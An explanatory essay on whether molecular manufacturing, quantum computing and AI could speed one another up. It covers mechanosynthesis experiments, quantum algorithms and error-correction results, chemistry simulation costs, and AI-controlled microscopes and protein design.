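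At room temperature, small parts shake and bend constantly. Cells use this motion to jostle soft molecules until they fit together, but a rigid machine has to resist it. Drexler's reply is the stiffness calculation above, which is sound but incomplete, because every joint, gear and support between the tool and the workpiece adds some flexibility. Ten parts in a row, each with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, have a combined stiffness of only 1 newton per metre. The wobble is then about three times as large, and in the example above the tool would miss about once in a hundred attempts. The whole machine therefore has to be very stiff, including parts that Drexler did not design in detail.

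Surfaces also attract one another strongly at this scale. Two flat solids a third of a nanometre apart pull together with a pressure of more than a thousand atmospheres, so loose parts could easily jam. The atoms at the surface of a small crystal may also rearrange, giving the part a different shape from the one designed. Supporters answer that a coating of hydrogen atoms occupies the reactive bonds at a surface, and that a shaft inside a close-fitting sleeve is pulled almost equally from all sides. Both answers are reasonable for well-chosen parts, but designers would have to check each part separately.

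A nanofactory would contain an enormous area of sliding surfaces, and Jones suspected that they would lose much more energy as heat than Drexler had estimated. *Nanosystems* covers energy loss and moving contacts in whole chapters, and argues that surfaces slide easily when their atoms do not line up, because the small forces resisting motion largely cancel. Experimenters have since measured very low friction between misaligned layers of graphite, though a graphite flake is much simpler than a train of gears. If friction turned out to be high, slowing the machinery tenfold would cut losses from drag about a hundredfold. Friction therefore seems more likely to limit how fast a nanofactory could run than to make one impossible.

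### The CBN experiments

A scanning tunnelling microscope (STM) holds a sharp tip about a nanometre from a surface and applies a voltage, so a small current crosses the gap. The current changes steeply with distance, which lets the instrument map individual atoms. Researchers have also used STMs to move atoms since about 1990. But making strong chemical bonds with an STM is difficult, because researchers rarely know how the last few atoms of the tip are arranged.

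Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues got round this by swapping the roles of probe and sample (*Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, 2025). Their probe ends in a clean, flat patch of silicon, tens of nanometres across, and upright molecules on the sample below act as the sharp tips. Each molecule produces an image of the patch and can also react with it, so the patch is the workpiece and the molecules are the tools. After using one molecule, the operator moves the probe over another and works on the same spot of silicon.

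The tool is a small cage of atoms, like a fragment of diamond, with three legs that bond to the silicon sample. Two carbon atoms and a protective iodine atom sit on top. Raising the voltage removes the iodine and leaves a very reactive carbon. In its first experiment, the team set the voltage to zero and brought this carbon towards a chosen hydrogen atom on the probe, 0.05 nanometres closer on each try. The tool removed a single hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 trials.

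The temperature was 4.4 kelvin, or 4.4 degrees above absolute zero. Ordinary reactions need heat to get over an energy barrier. The team calculated that the barrier here was about 1.2 electronvolts at the larger of two distances, more than 3,000 times the typical thermal energy at 4.4 kelvin. At a critical distance the barrier disappeared, so the hydrogen moved across without needing heat.

In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of tool to add atoms. They started with silicon covered in hydrogen, which makes it unreactive, and used voltage pulses to remove two hydrogen atoms on opposite sides of a shallow trough. Then, again at zero voltage, they brought a tool closer in steps of 0.05 nanometres, taking an image after each step. The outer of the tool's two carbons bonded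 to the silicon. When the tool withdrew, its bond to the carbon pair broke, and the pair's free end swung over and bonded to the other side of the trough.

The team repeated this with fresh tools to draw an X from nine carbon pairs, which stayed in place for days to weeks at 4 kelvin. The team identified the pairs partly by comparing images with simulations. *Electron-Induced Formation of C2 on Si(100) from Acetylene and Ethylene* (2026), from the same company, supports this identification. It describes making the same structure by stripping hydrogen from gas molecules that had landed at random on silicon, whereas the tool puts carbon where the operator wants it.

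Cowie and colleagues also added a second pair of carbons to a pair already in place, which made a four-carbon chain that nobody had reported before. Two such chains side by side take four steps:

| Step | Successes | Yield | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% | 89–96% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91–99% |
| Extend one pair into a four-carbon chain | 45 of 49 | 92% | 81–97% |
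| Extend the other pair | 27 of 32 | 84% | 68–93% |

In nine of the 351 attempts, the tool took a hydrogen atom from a neighbouring site instead of depositing its carbon. Some failures in the last step probably happened because new carbon bonded to the neighbouring chain. That would be a mild form of the crowding Smalley had in mind. With only 32 attempts at that step, though, the lower yield could also be partly due to chance.

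In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) used the same tool on bare silicon, where it was much less predictable. It left its carbon in 107 of 197 attempts and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. The team could plan only about five steps in a row. To strengthen the grip, they then made a new tool with shorter legs and a carbon atom in place of the germanium atom that had held the carbon pair. The new tool removed silicon in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. They used it to cut an L shape by removing about ten atoms. When one step left a loose silicon atom behind, they picked it up with another tool, a first simple case of error correction.

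A true success rate of about 96 percent could still produce a hundred successes in a hundred attempts. Blue and colleagues also saw the kind of rearrangement that worried Jones. After they removed silicon atoms from neighbouring rows, the remaining atoms sometimes paired up in new positions.

These experiments largely answer Smalley's original objections. One tool at a time was enough, the reactions needed no water, and the tool usually released what it was holding. Smalley's broader point, that chemistry is hard to direct, has held up better. Cowie and colleagues calculated that the bond that had to break in the carbon experiments was very slightly stronger than the one that had to hold, and they learned which would break by experiment. If that is typical, each new reaction will need its own laboratory work, and a nanofactory would need many reactions.

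The Canadian government and the Canadian Bank Note Company paid for the research, and CBN Nano Technologies hopes to sell products based on it. Freitas and Merkle co-wrote all three papers. *Mechanosynthesis*, an overview of the work, connects it to more than two decades of their theoretical research on tools and reactions.

### From 18 atoms to a factory

The experiments and Drexler's design differ in nearly every respect:

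| | Drexler's design (calculated) | CBN experiments (measured) |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per operation | 10⁻¹⁵, or 10⁻⁸ for the minimal assembler | About 7% when adding carbon; none in 163 attempts to remove silicon with the new tool |
| Temperature | Room temperature | 4 K for adding carbon; 4 K and 77 K for removing silicon |
| Output | 1 kg an hour | Patterns of up to 18 carbon atoms |
| Tools | Reloaded and reused | Each molecule used once |

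A 7 percent error rate is impressive for a single reaction but far too high for a long series. Multiplying the four yields for the pair of chains suggests that about 70 percent of attempts should produce the whole eight-carbon pattern. If every step worked 93 percent of the time, ten steps in a row would succeed 48 percent of the time, and a hundred would succeed about once in 1,400 attempts. An even chance of completing a million steps would require a failure rate below one in a million per step.

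If operators could notice and undo 99 percent of failures, the effective failure rate would fall from 7 percent to 0.07 percent, and a hundred-step structure would succeed about 93 percent of the time. For a million-step structure to have an even chance, they could leave only about one failure in 100,000 unrepaired. Operators can already see with the microscope when a step has gone wrong, but removing one loose atom falls far short of being able to undo any mistake.

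Builders could also make small blocks and throw away the bad ones. At 93 percent per step, about 21 attempts at a ten-step block should give ten good blocks, or about 210 steps in total. Building the same hundred-step structure in one go, restarting after every failure, would take about 20,000 steps on average. The saving assumes that someone can inspect every block and join the good ones without fail. Freitas and Merkle describe this approach and note that output becomes very low if the factory discards too many parts. So far nobody has lifted a finished block off the silicon or joined two together.

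Speed is an equally serious problem. Each placement needs several images, and an STM image usually takes minutes. If each placement took ten minutes in all, building a minimal assembler of 20 million atoms, two atoms at a time, would take about 190 years. At one placement a second, it would take about four months, which is long but conceivable. Automation, including AI-run microscopes, might achieve that speed. But a flawless assembler would still require a failure rate, after repairs, about a million times lower than today's. It would also need parts that move in three dimensions, while the carbon structures made so far lie flat on a surface and do not move.

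Using many probes at once would not be enough either. Barrera and colleagues made an array of silicon points about 4 micrometres apart to check how well their probes were made. A square centimetre has room for about six million points at that spacing. Even if each placed a million atoms a second, they would need about 250 years to make a gram. Microchip methods can't pack in enough tools, so earlier molecular tools would have to make most of the tools in a nanofactory. Going from one assembler to 14 million billion takes 54 doublings, which would take a little over two days at Drexler's doubling time of one hour, or four and a half years if each doubling took a month.

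Copying requires a complete set of reactions, including those that reload the tools. In 2008 Freitas and Merkle described nine tools that, in simulation, could build diamond and rebuild one another. CBN's experiments have tested only a few reactions, with tools the team makes by ordinary chemistry.

Mechanosynthesis could be useful long before anyone builds a nanofactory, because some devices need only a few well-placed atoms. Cowie and colleagues mention molecular electronics and silicon-based quantum devices. According to a project page from the US Department of Energy, atomically precise products are expected to enter "early premium markets" before spreading more widely. Such sales could pay for better tools, but would not on their own lead to machines that copy themselves.

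### The route through proteins and DNA

Drexler originally planned to start with proteins rather than a microscope, and his 1981 paper proposed designing them to act as machine parts. In the path set out in the last chapters of *Nanosystems*, engineers would first let large molecules assemble themselves in a liquid, then use them to build simple positioning devices that also work in liquid. Those devices would make better ones, and eventually a sealed, dry interior where diamond-like materials could be built. Reviewing the book for *Nature* in 1993, Philip Ball suggested that chemical methods might reach some of its goals more directly.

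Biology already has most of what the microscope route lacks. A bacterial ribosome links amino acids at up to about 20 a second and makes a mistake roughly once in every few thousand to ten thousand. At one mistake per ten thousand, about 97 percent of proteins 300 amino acids long have no mistakes. A bacterium contains thousands of ribosomes and, in warm water with cheap raw materials, can copy itself, ribosomes included, in as little as 20 minutes.

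Engineers have learned to use some of this machinery. In 2006 Paul Rothemund showed how to fold a long strand of DNA into almost any flat shape about 100 nanometres across by adding about 200 short strands that pin it together. One drop of liquid can hold billions of copies. *Engines of Creation at 40* (Ventura, 2026) contrasts the nanofactory, which is still a long-term goal, with DNA folding and AI protein design, which laboratories now use. Chemists have also built simple machines that work somewhat like the ribosome. In 2013 David Leigh's group described one that moved along a molecular track and joined three amino acids in a fixed order, but it needed hours for each one.

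The weakness of this route is its materials. Diamond is hundreds of times as stiff as most proteins, so by the formula for σ a protein arm would wobble far more than a diamond arm of the same shape. Proteins and DNA also fall apart at temperatures that diamond survives, and most of them need water. These limits are serious for engines, strong structural parts and the rigid machinery in Drexler's designs, but they may not matter for medicines, sensors or catalysts, where soft molecules often work very well.

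The two routes therefore have nearly opposite problems. CBN can place carbon at chosen points on a hard crystal, but only slowly, in extreme cold and in tiny amounts. Biological methods produce huge numbers of precise molecules at room temperature, but those molecules are soft. A combined approach might use DNA or protein frames to hold many hard tools in position at once, which would help with the shortage of tools. It would need reactions that work near water, or a way to dry the frames without ruining them. Nobody has yet used a protein or DNA machine to build even a small piece of diamond atom by atom.

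## Quantum computing: which problems it speeds up and which it does not

Quantum computers are enormously faster than ordinary computers at a few kinds of problem, somewhat faster at many others, and no faster at most of the work that computers do today. The convergence argument requires both that people can build large quantum computers (Premise 2) and that these machines would contribute something substantial to the other technologies (Premise 3). The experiments of 2026 make Premise 2 look increasingly likely, but the case for Premise 3 has weakened because ordinary computers have caught up on the best-known test problem in chemistry.

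### Why it cannot simply try every answer

Reading a quantum computer's qubits gives only one answer, even if the computer has, as is popularly claimed, tried every answer at once. Unless the wrong answers have cancelled out before the reading, the result is no better than guessing one answer and checking it on an ordinary computer.

Cancelling is possible because amplitudes, unlike probabilities, can be negative. A common operation called the Hadamard gate turns a 0 into a combination with amplitudes 1/√2 for 0 and 1/√2 for 1, so a reading gives either value half the time. It turns a 1 into a combination with amplitudes 1/√2 for 0 and −1/√2 for 1. If the gate acts on a 0 twice, there are two routes to a final 1, with amplitudes +1/2 and −1/2, which cancel. The two routes to a final 0 both have amplitude +1/2, which add up to 1, so the qubit always reads 0. A second coin toss, by contrast,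 never undoes the randomness of the first. Physicists call the way amplitudes add and cancel "interference".

A small example that goes back to the physicist David Deutsch in 1985 turns interference into a speedup. Suppose a slow program *f* takes one bit and returns one bit, and someone wants to know whether *f*(0) and *f*(1) are equal. An ordinary computer has to run the program twice. A quantum computer prepares an equal combination of 0 and 1 and runs the program once, in a form that reverses the sign of the amplitude wherever the program returns 1. If the signs are now s₀ and s₁, each either +1 or −1, another Hadamard gate gives

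amplitude of 0 = (s₀ + s₁)/2, amplitude of 1 = (s₀ − s₁)/2.

Measuring the qubit gives 0 if the two values are equal and 1 if they differ, but does not reveal either value. The largest known quantum speedups also come from finding a pattern across a huge number of values without listing them.

### Shor's algorithm

The mathematician Peter Shor found the most famous such pattern in 1994. To factor 15, one can use the powers of 7. When divided by 15, they leave the remainders 7, 4, 13, 1, 7, 4, 13, 1 and so on, repeating every four steps. The remainder halfway through the cycle is 4, and the numbers one below and one above it, 3 and 5, are the factors of 15. The method works for most starting numbers, not just 7, but when the number to be factored is hundreds of digits long, the cycle is too long to list.

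Shor's algorithm puts all the exponents into one combination, calculates the remainders, and then applies the quantum Fourier transform, which cancels amplitudes that don't fit the length of the cycle. An ordinary computer can usually work out that length from the number the reading gives. If it can't, the user runs the algorithm again.

Increasing the size of the number to be factored from 1,024 to 2,048 bits multiplies the work by about eight for a simple version of Shor's algorithm and, by the standard formula, by about a billion for the best known classical method. People usually call this speedup exponential, although the classical work grows a little more slowly than that. Mathematicians have looked for a fast classical method for decades, but nobody has proved that one is impossible.

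Much of today's encryption depends on factoring being hard, but factoring quickly does not help anyone design a molecule or train an AI system. Problems with a hidden cycle are rare, and researchers have found only a few other speedups this large. One candidate is decoded quantum interferometry, which Stephen Jordan and colleagues published in 2025. It uses the quantum Fourier transform to turn certain optimisation problems into problems of correcting errors in a coded message. Google researchers estimated that solving one such problem, fitting a curve through as many target points as possible, would take a few million quantum operations, compared with more than 10²³ operations for the best classical method they knew. Most scheduling or design problems do not have as much algebraic structure as this one.

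### Grover's algorithm and its break-even point

In 1996 Lov Grover published an algorithm for problems with no known structure, such as finding the one password that opens a file. Each round reverses the sign of the right answer's amplitude and then reflects every amplitude about the average. With four possible answers, all amplitudes start at 1/2. Reversing the right answer's sign makes the average 1/4, and the reflection then changes the wrong answers' amplitudes to 0 and the right answer's to 1, so one round is enough.

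With *N* possible answers, Grover's algorithm needs about (π/4)√N rounds. For a million answers that is 785 rounds, while a classical search needs 500,000 guesses on average. Charles Bennett and colleagues proved in the 1990s that no quantum algorithm can do fundamentally better on this kind of search, because each check can move only a small amount of amplitude towards the right answer. A quantum computer therefore cannot find the answer simply by trying every possibility at once. A search that takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps classically still takes about 2⁵⁰ on a quantum computer.

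Even this gain can disappear on real machines. Error correction makes every quantum step slow because each step requires many physical operations and measurements. Most of the resources in a long calculation go to Toffoli gates, which flip one qubit if two others are both 1. *Exact verification of Givens rotation circuits for efficient quantum phase estimation* (Fu and Shang, 2026) cites a design by Guang Hao Low and colleagues that would perform a billion Toffoli gates in 8.6 hours, or one about every 31 microseconds. By comparison, the American supercomputer Frontier does about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations a second.

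Suppose that checking one candidate takes 1,000 steps on either machine. The quantum computer then needs 0.031 seconds per round, and Frontier makes 1.1 × 10¹⁵ checks a second. The average search times are

quantum: 0.031 × (π/4)√N seconds, classical: N / (2.2 × 10¹⁵) seconds.

They are equal when *N* is about 3 × 10²⁷. At that size, both machines would need about 41,000 years. The quantum computer wins any longer search, but nobody could wait for the answer. The result depends heavily on the rival and on the quantum clock:

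| Classical rival | Time per quantum gate | *N* at break-even | Search time at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 31 microseconds | 3 × 10²⁷ | 41,000 years |
| One chip doing 10¹² operations a second | 31 microseconds | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 2 weeks |
| Frontier | 31 nanoseconds | 3 × 10²¹ | 2 weeks |

The break-even time grows with the square of the time per gate, so making gates a thousand times faster would cut it by a factor of a million. A hundred quantum computers sharing a Grover search finish only ten times sooner than one, whereas a hundred classical machines finish a hundred times sooner. Comparing Frontier's operations with Toffoli gates also favors the quantum computer, because one Frontier operation handles many-digit numbers while a Toffoli gate handles only three qubits. Grover's algorithm will probably be useful only if quantum gates become much faster, or for long searches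 that cannot be split among many processors.

### Error correction on Helios

An ordinary computer can protect a bit by storing three copies and taking a majority vote. If each copy flips 1 percent of the time, the vote goes wrong only when at least two flip, about 0.03 percent of the time. This method does not work for qubits, because an unknown quantum state cannot be copied and reading a qubit destroys its combination of 0 and 1. A quantum code instead spreads one logical qubit over many physical ones and measures only whether groups of them are consistent. These checks reveal where an error probably happened without revealing the stored information. They must also detect errors that reverse the sign of an amplitude, which do not occur in ordinary bits.

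A bigger code corrects more errors but has more parts that can fail. Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, give the usual rule for which effect wins:

p_L ∝ (p / p_th)^((d+1)/2).

Here p_L is the logical error rate, p is the physical error rate and p_th is a threshold that depends on the code. The distance, d, is the smallest number of physical errors that can change the stored information undetected. Each increase of 2 in d divides p_L by p_th/p when p is below the threshold, but a larger code increases p_L when p is above it.

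Helios, a machine built by the company Quantinuum, uses 98 barium atoms as qubits, each with one electron removed. Lavasani and colleagues stored logical qubits on it in codes of three sizes, and ran 20 rounds of checks each time:

| Distance | Physical qubits used | Logical errors per million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 550 |
| 5 | 37 | 38 |
| 7 | 73 | 5 |

Each step up in size cut the error rate about twelvefold. The last figure is based on three failures in 29,000 runs, so the true rate could easily be 3 or 9 per million. The experiment measured errors per round of correction on a logical qubit that was only being stored, although Quantinuum's press release gives the figure as five errors per million operations. At distance 5, about 70 of every million gates between two logical qubits had errors. Helios is too small to run that test at distance 7.

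That test used only Clifford gates, which ordinary computers can simulate easily. Useful algorithms also need T gates or Toffoli gates, which are much harder to perform reliably. Another Quantinuum experiment on Helios, *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (2026), packed two logical qubits into one code block. Its error rates were higher, at about 46 per million rounds and 280 per million two-qubit gates, but the encoded qubits still did better than bare ones.

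If the twelvefold improvement continued, distance 21 would bring the error rate to about one in seven trillion per round. A thousand logical qubits could then run for a billion steps with about a one in seven chance of failure. Based on the pattern in the table, each logical qubit would need 661 physical qubits, or about 660,000 in all, before counting the extra qubits for Toffoli gates. Robin Blume-Kohout of Sandia National Laboratories made a similar guess, "less than a million physical qubits", in Rojas's news report *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* (2026).

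Engineers would still have to build a machine thousands of times larger than Helios without making its qubits worse, and it would have to be faster. A round of error correction on Helios seems to take a few milliseconds, and at that pace a billion steps in a row would take a month or more. Superconducting machines are roughly a thousand times faster but have higher error rates. None of these problems looks like a physical barrier, so the Helios results are good evidence for the quantum half of premise 2.

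### The 70-logical-qubit calculation

Rojas's report, published on December 3, 2026, was mainly about a different machine, which had used 70 logical qubits to finish a calculation in 15 minutes. According to the report, no supercomputer could check the result in a reasonable time, but it had already been checked by August. The report's figures come from a press release that IBM (2026) issued on July 30, based on *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity*, a paper by Martiel, Chung and colleagues (2026) at IBM and the University of Chicago.

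The "logical" qubits in this experiment were much less protected than those on Helios. The original run used 97 physical qubits for 70 logical ones, enough to detect errors but not to correct them, so the researchers discarded every run in which they detected an error. In a later version of the experiment, they kept about 4 runs in 10,000. Doubling the size of the calculation would square that fraction, to about 1 in 7 million, and collecting the same amount of data would take almost four weeks instead of a quarter of an hour. Martiel and colleagues acknowledge that error detection cannot be scaled up indefinitely.

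The task was to repeatedly run a random sequence of gates and read the output. It has no practical use, but researchers thought an ordinary computer could not reproduce it. The 70 qubits formed an open chain, each interacting only with its neighbours, through 70 layers of gates. Simulating the chain layer by layer means tracking 2⁷⁰ amplitudes. In *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*, Manabe, Gu and Pan (2026) instead worked along the chain from one end to the other, which needs only about 2³⁵ numbers at a time. They calculated the probabilities of all 2,051 published outputs in 37 minutes on 256 graphics chips, and found that the quantum computer had done about as well as IBM claimed.

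Martiel and colleagues responded by closing the chain into a ring of 64 qubits, which removes the shortcut. Manabe and colleagues think the new version is beyond their method. The IBM machine may therefore have done something that no ordinary computer can practically repeat, though a better classical method could still prove otherwise. Quantum Frontiers' *What is next in quantum advantage?* suggests aiming next for about 100 logical qubits and a task whose answer an ordinary computer can easily verify.

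### FeMoco, the test case for chemistry

Simulating molecules is the use of quantum computers most important to convergence, because accurate simulation could help chemists design new catalysts, drugs and materials. Electrons in a molecule occupy regions called orbitals, and their state is a combination of all possible arrangements. The number of arrangements grows exponentially with the number of orbitals. *Enabling Chemically Accurate Quantum Phase Estimation in the Early Fault-Tolerant Regime* (Kanasugi, Toshio and colleagues, 2026) puts the limit of exact classical calculations at about 20 electrons in 20 orbitals. A quantum computer can store a molecule's state directly, using two qubits per orbital.

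The usual algorithm for finding a molecule's lowest energy is quantum phase estimation. It starts from an approximation of the molecule's lowest-energy state and simulates how that state evolves. The phase of a state with definite energy (a generalisation of the sign of an amplitude) changes at a rate proportional to that energy, and the algorithm uses interference to measure the rate. The more closely the starting state resembles the true one, the higher the chance of getting the lowest energy. If that chance is 1 percent, the user has to repeat the calculation about a hundred times. For most molecules the starting state has to come from a classical calculation, and if the true state is simple enough to approximate well, classical methods may also be able to find the energy. Nobody has established that quantum computers have an exponential advantage for chemistry in general.

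The standard test is the iron–molybdenum cofactor, or FeMoco. It is a cluster of seven iron atoms, one molybdenum, nine sulfur and one carbon in nitrogenase, an enzyme that some bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. Industry makes ammonia at high temperature and pressure, so chemists would like to know how the enzyme works without either. Researchers use two simplified models of FeMoco, with 54 and 76 orbitals. The larger has 113 electrons, which can be arranged in roughly 4 × 10³⁵ ways. Researchers aim to calculate the lowest energy to within "chemical accuracy", about 1 kilocalorie per mole, which is roughly the precision needed to predict reaction rates.

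Better algorithms have greatly reduced the estimated time for the quantum calculation. In 2021 Joonho Lee and colleagues estimated that the larger model would need about four million physical qubits and almost four days. Low and colleagues cut the estimate to 8.6 hours with a similar number of qubits. Fu and Shang have since simplified the most computationally demanding part of that algorithm, which should shorten the run by about another tenth.

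The biggest cut in qubits comes from changing the hardware. The French company Alice & Bob is developing "cat" qubits, which store information in microwaves bouncing inside a small cavity. Adding energy to the cavity makes flips between 0 and 1 exponentially rarer, while sign errors increase only in proportion. The code then has to correct only sign errors, which takes far fewer qubits. On this basis a team from the company, Kroell, Jacinto and colleagues (2026), in *Ground-state energy estimation compiled on cat qubits*, estimated that 6,808 physical qubits could handle the smaller FeMoco model in 23.6 hours. By contrast, Koh, Gratsea and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry*, assumed trapped ions and a conventional code, and arrived at millions of qubits:

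| Estimate | Orbitals | Physical qubits | Time for one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low and colleagues, as cited by Fu and Shang | 76 | 4.5 million | 8.6 hours |
| Koh and colleagues | 76 | 6–16 million | 33 hours |
| Kroell and colleagues | 76 | 7,462 | 3.3 days |
| Kroell and colleagues | 54 | 6,808 | 23.6 hours |

The cat-qubit figures depend on flips between 0 and 1 occurring only about once in 10¹⁶ operations. At a rate of one in 10¹¹, the smaller model would need about 12,000 qubits. Kroell and colleagues also point out that an ordinary computer solved the smaller model in 2019, so the 6,808-qubit figure is for a calculation that no longer needs a quantum computer.

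Zhai, Li and colleagues then simulated the larger model in *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy* (January 2026). They found that FeMoco is hard to simulate mainly because it has many competing states, most of which are fairly simple on their own. They ranked 78,750 rough arrangements of the electrons with a fast method, then passed the best ones to slower, more accurate methods. Two quite different methods gave energies that differed by only about 0.6 kilocalories per mole. Both results relied on extrapolation, and the team's more cautious estimate of the uncertainty was 1.25 kilocalories per mole.

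If the software could use all of Frontier efficiently, the most computationally demanding part of this calculation would take 46 seconds. Reaching the same accuracy without extrapolating would take an estimated 22.9 hours, compared with 8.6 hours on Low and colleagues' quantum computer. The classical method is therefore much faster if chemists trust the extrapolation, but takes about 2.7 times as long as the quantum method if they do not.

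Koh and colleagues compared the cost of quantum and classical computing for FeMoco and six other molecular models, including iron–sulfur clusters and ruthenium catalysts. They assumed that a fault-tolerant quantum computer would rent for $7,000 an hour, the current price of a machine with just 36 physical qubits. Even at that very optimistic price, classical computing was cheaper for six of the seven models. The quantum computer would have had to rent for less than $1,388 an hour to be cheaper for any of those six. A model's size was a poor guide to its difficulty. The break-even price was about $170 an hour for an iron–sulfur cluster with 36 orbitals but only 11 cents an hour for a ruthenium catalyst with 100.

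FeMoco was the exception, with a break-even price between $721 and $12,114 an hour. Zhai and colleagues' main runs used about 2.8 million processor-hours, which would cost about $114,000 at the rates Koh and colleagues assume, while 8.6 quantum hours would cost about $60,000. Without extrapolation, the classical calculation would cost about $170 million. On both estimates, a quantum computer could cost less than a classical one for the hardest molecules, if it were as cheap to rent as a small quantum computer is today.

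The best remaining argument for using quantum computers for chemistry is reliability. Kanasugi and colleagues explain that users of phase estimation choose in advance how much error to accept, whereas users of the leading classical methods must estimate the error afterwards and can misjudge it. For one model of cytochrome P450, an enzyme that breaks down drugs, Koh and colleagues found that a published classical energy was wrong by at least 20 kilocalories per mole, although the calculation had appeared to converge. Kanasugi and colleagues estimate that a quantum computer with about 100,000 physical qubits could handle molecules with 20 to 50 orbitals in days to weeks. Chemists might use such a machine mainly to check classical results, and perhaps to simulate how electrons move during a reaction, which is often harder for classical methods than finding the lowest energy.

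### What quantum computers could do for AI

Training an AI model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. In 2009 Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd published an algorithm, known as HHL, that seemed to make this kind of mathematics dramatically faster. It solves a suitable system of *N* linear equations in a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of *N*. The amplitudes of 30 qubits can hold a billion numbers. Over the next decade researchers used HHL and related methods to propose exponentially faster versions of many machine-learning techniques.

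The main difficulty is loading the numbers into those amplitudes. Loading a billion arbitrary numbers takes about a billion steps, or 8.6 hours at 31 microseconds per step. An AI chip can read the same numbers from its memory in about a millisecond. A quantum memory that loaded them all in parallel would solve the problem, but it would need at least a billion reliable quantum components, and nobody has built anything close. Reading out the answer is just as hard, because the solution is also a set of amplitudes and each run reveals only a small piece of it. Reading all billion numbers would take at least a billion runs. HHL is therefore useful only if the data are easy to generate and the user wants a summary of the answer.

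HHL is also hard to run on present hardware. *Fault-tolerant execution of error-corrected quantum algorithms* (2026) describes a small encoded version run on Helios. Readings that indicate an error appeared more than 30 percent of the time. The researchers could not fully explain why, but they suspected errors in idle qubits.

Some of the promised speedups turned out not to need a quantum computer. In 2016 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash described a quantum algorithm for recommending products to customers that was exponentially faster than any known classical method. Two years later Ewin Tang found a classical algorithm nearly as good. The quantum algorithm assumed that the data were already stored in a form that made loading easy. Tang showed that the same form lets an ordinary computer quickly sample entries at random, picking larger ones more often, and that a fairly small sample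 is enough. Researchers soon found similar classical replacements for quantum methods of clustering and data compression. HHL's speedup still holds for some kinds of equations, but not for the kind that appears in most simple machine learning.

Others have tried to train quantum circuits directly, much as engineers train neural networks. In large circuits, a small change to any setting usually has almost no effect on the result, so the training program can't calculate which way to adjust it. Circuits designed to avoid this problem are often simple enough for an ordinary computer to simulate. In 2025 Hsin-Yuan Huang and colleagues at Google found a family of circuits that seem to avoid both problems, and tested them on a 68-qubit processor. The circuits learned to produce random patterns that are hard for ordinary computers to generate. But the patterns they learned came from quantum circuits,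 and nobody knows whether text, images or other useful data have the right structure for this method.

The gains are clearer when the data are already quantum. Also in 2025, a team led from the Technical University of Denmark learned the pattern of noise in an optical system using pairs of entangled light beams, whose properties are linked more closely than classical physics allows. The team needed several hundred billion times fewer measurements than any method without entanglement. This advantage would help scientists study quantum devices and perhaps materials, but it would not help a language model learn from text.

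The most interesting result for ordinary data probably comes from *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (2026), by Haimeng Zhao, Huang and colleagues. Their method feeds examples through the quantum computer one at a time and discards each after use, instead of loading the whole dataset. They proved that a small quantum computer can do certain sorting and summarising tasks that would require an exponentially larger classical computer. In tests on film reviews and gene activity in single cells, they calculated that fewer than 60 logical qubits could replace classical machines 10,000 to a million times larger.

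The proof is important because it holds even if classical algorithms improve. But the saving is in memory, and even a million times 60 is only 60 million, a small amount of data for a phone. The advantage would matter only for much larger problems. The quantum computer would also have to process each example at the same slow clock speed that makes large Grover searches impractical, so a company that already owns a data centre would have little reason to switch.

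## How far each technology would speed up the others

Each of the three technologies could speed up the other two, but the evidence for these six links is very uneven. AI already helps researchers move single molecules, design proteins and correct errors in quantum computers. Nanofactories and large quantum computers do not exist yet, so the case that they could speed up AI consists mostly of calculations.

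### AI and molecular manufacturing

AI could speed up molecular manufacturing by operating the instruments or designing the molecules. Narasimha, Telychko and colleagues tested the first idea at Oak Ridge National Laboratory (*Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States*, 2025). Their AI system used the tip of a scanning tunneling microscope to drag carbon monoxide molecules across a copper surface at 9.7 kelvin.

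One neural network finds the molecules in a scan, and a standard matching program assigns one to each target site. A second network sets the voltage, the current (which controls how close the tip comes) and the tip speed for each move. It learned through reinforcement learning, trying actions and coming to favour those that earned high scores. A move earned 100 points if it brought a molecule within a set distance of its target, and otherwise at most 10, depending on how much of the distance remained.

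The system arranged 37 molecules in a pattern that makes electrons in the copper surface behave like those in graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. According to AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026), this took about 900 moves over 25 hours, or about 24 moves and 40 minutes per molecule. An operator still had to repair the tip occasionally, and the team retrained the network after fitting a new tip.

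At that pace, Freitas and Merkle's minimal assembler would take about 760 years to build. The task was also easier than mechanosynthesis, because the molecules slide across copper without forming strong new bonds. In one structure the team accepted errors of up to 0.3 nanometres, about the distance between neighbouring copper atoms. So far the AI has mainly freed skilled people from operating the microscope.

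A system in Singapore came closer to real chemistry. NUS's *AI-enabled atomic robotic probe to advance quantum material manufacturing* (2024) describes a probe controlled by neural networks trained on surface chemists' experience. The probe removes hydrogen from chosen places on a single molecule so that new carbon rings form.

AI has done much more for protein design, which matters for the biological route to nanotechnology. In November 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* announced small proteins that bound to all five chosen targets. Of the 322 designs tested, 35 (10.9 percent) bound, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026). GPT-6.2 designed the shapes, and specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and screened the candidates. RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, had a success rate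 of 19 percent in the paper that introduced it. OpenAI's models did better at redesigning the parts of existing antibodies that touch a target. About two-thirds of those designs still bound, probably because most of the structure was already known to work.

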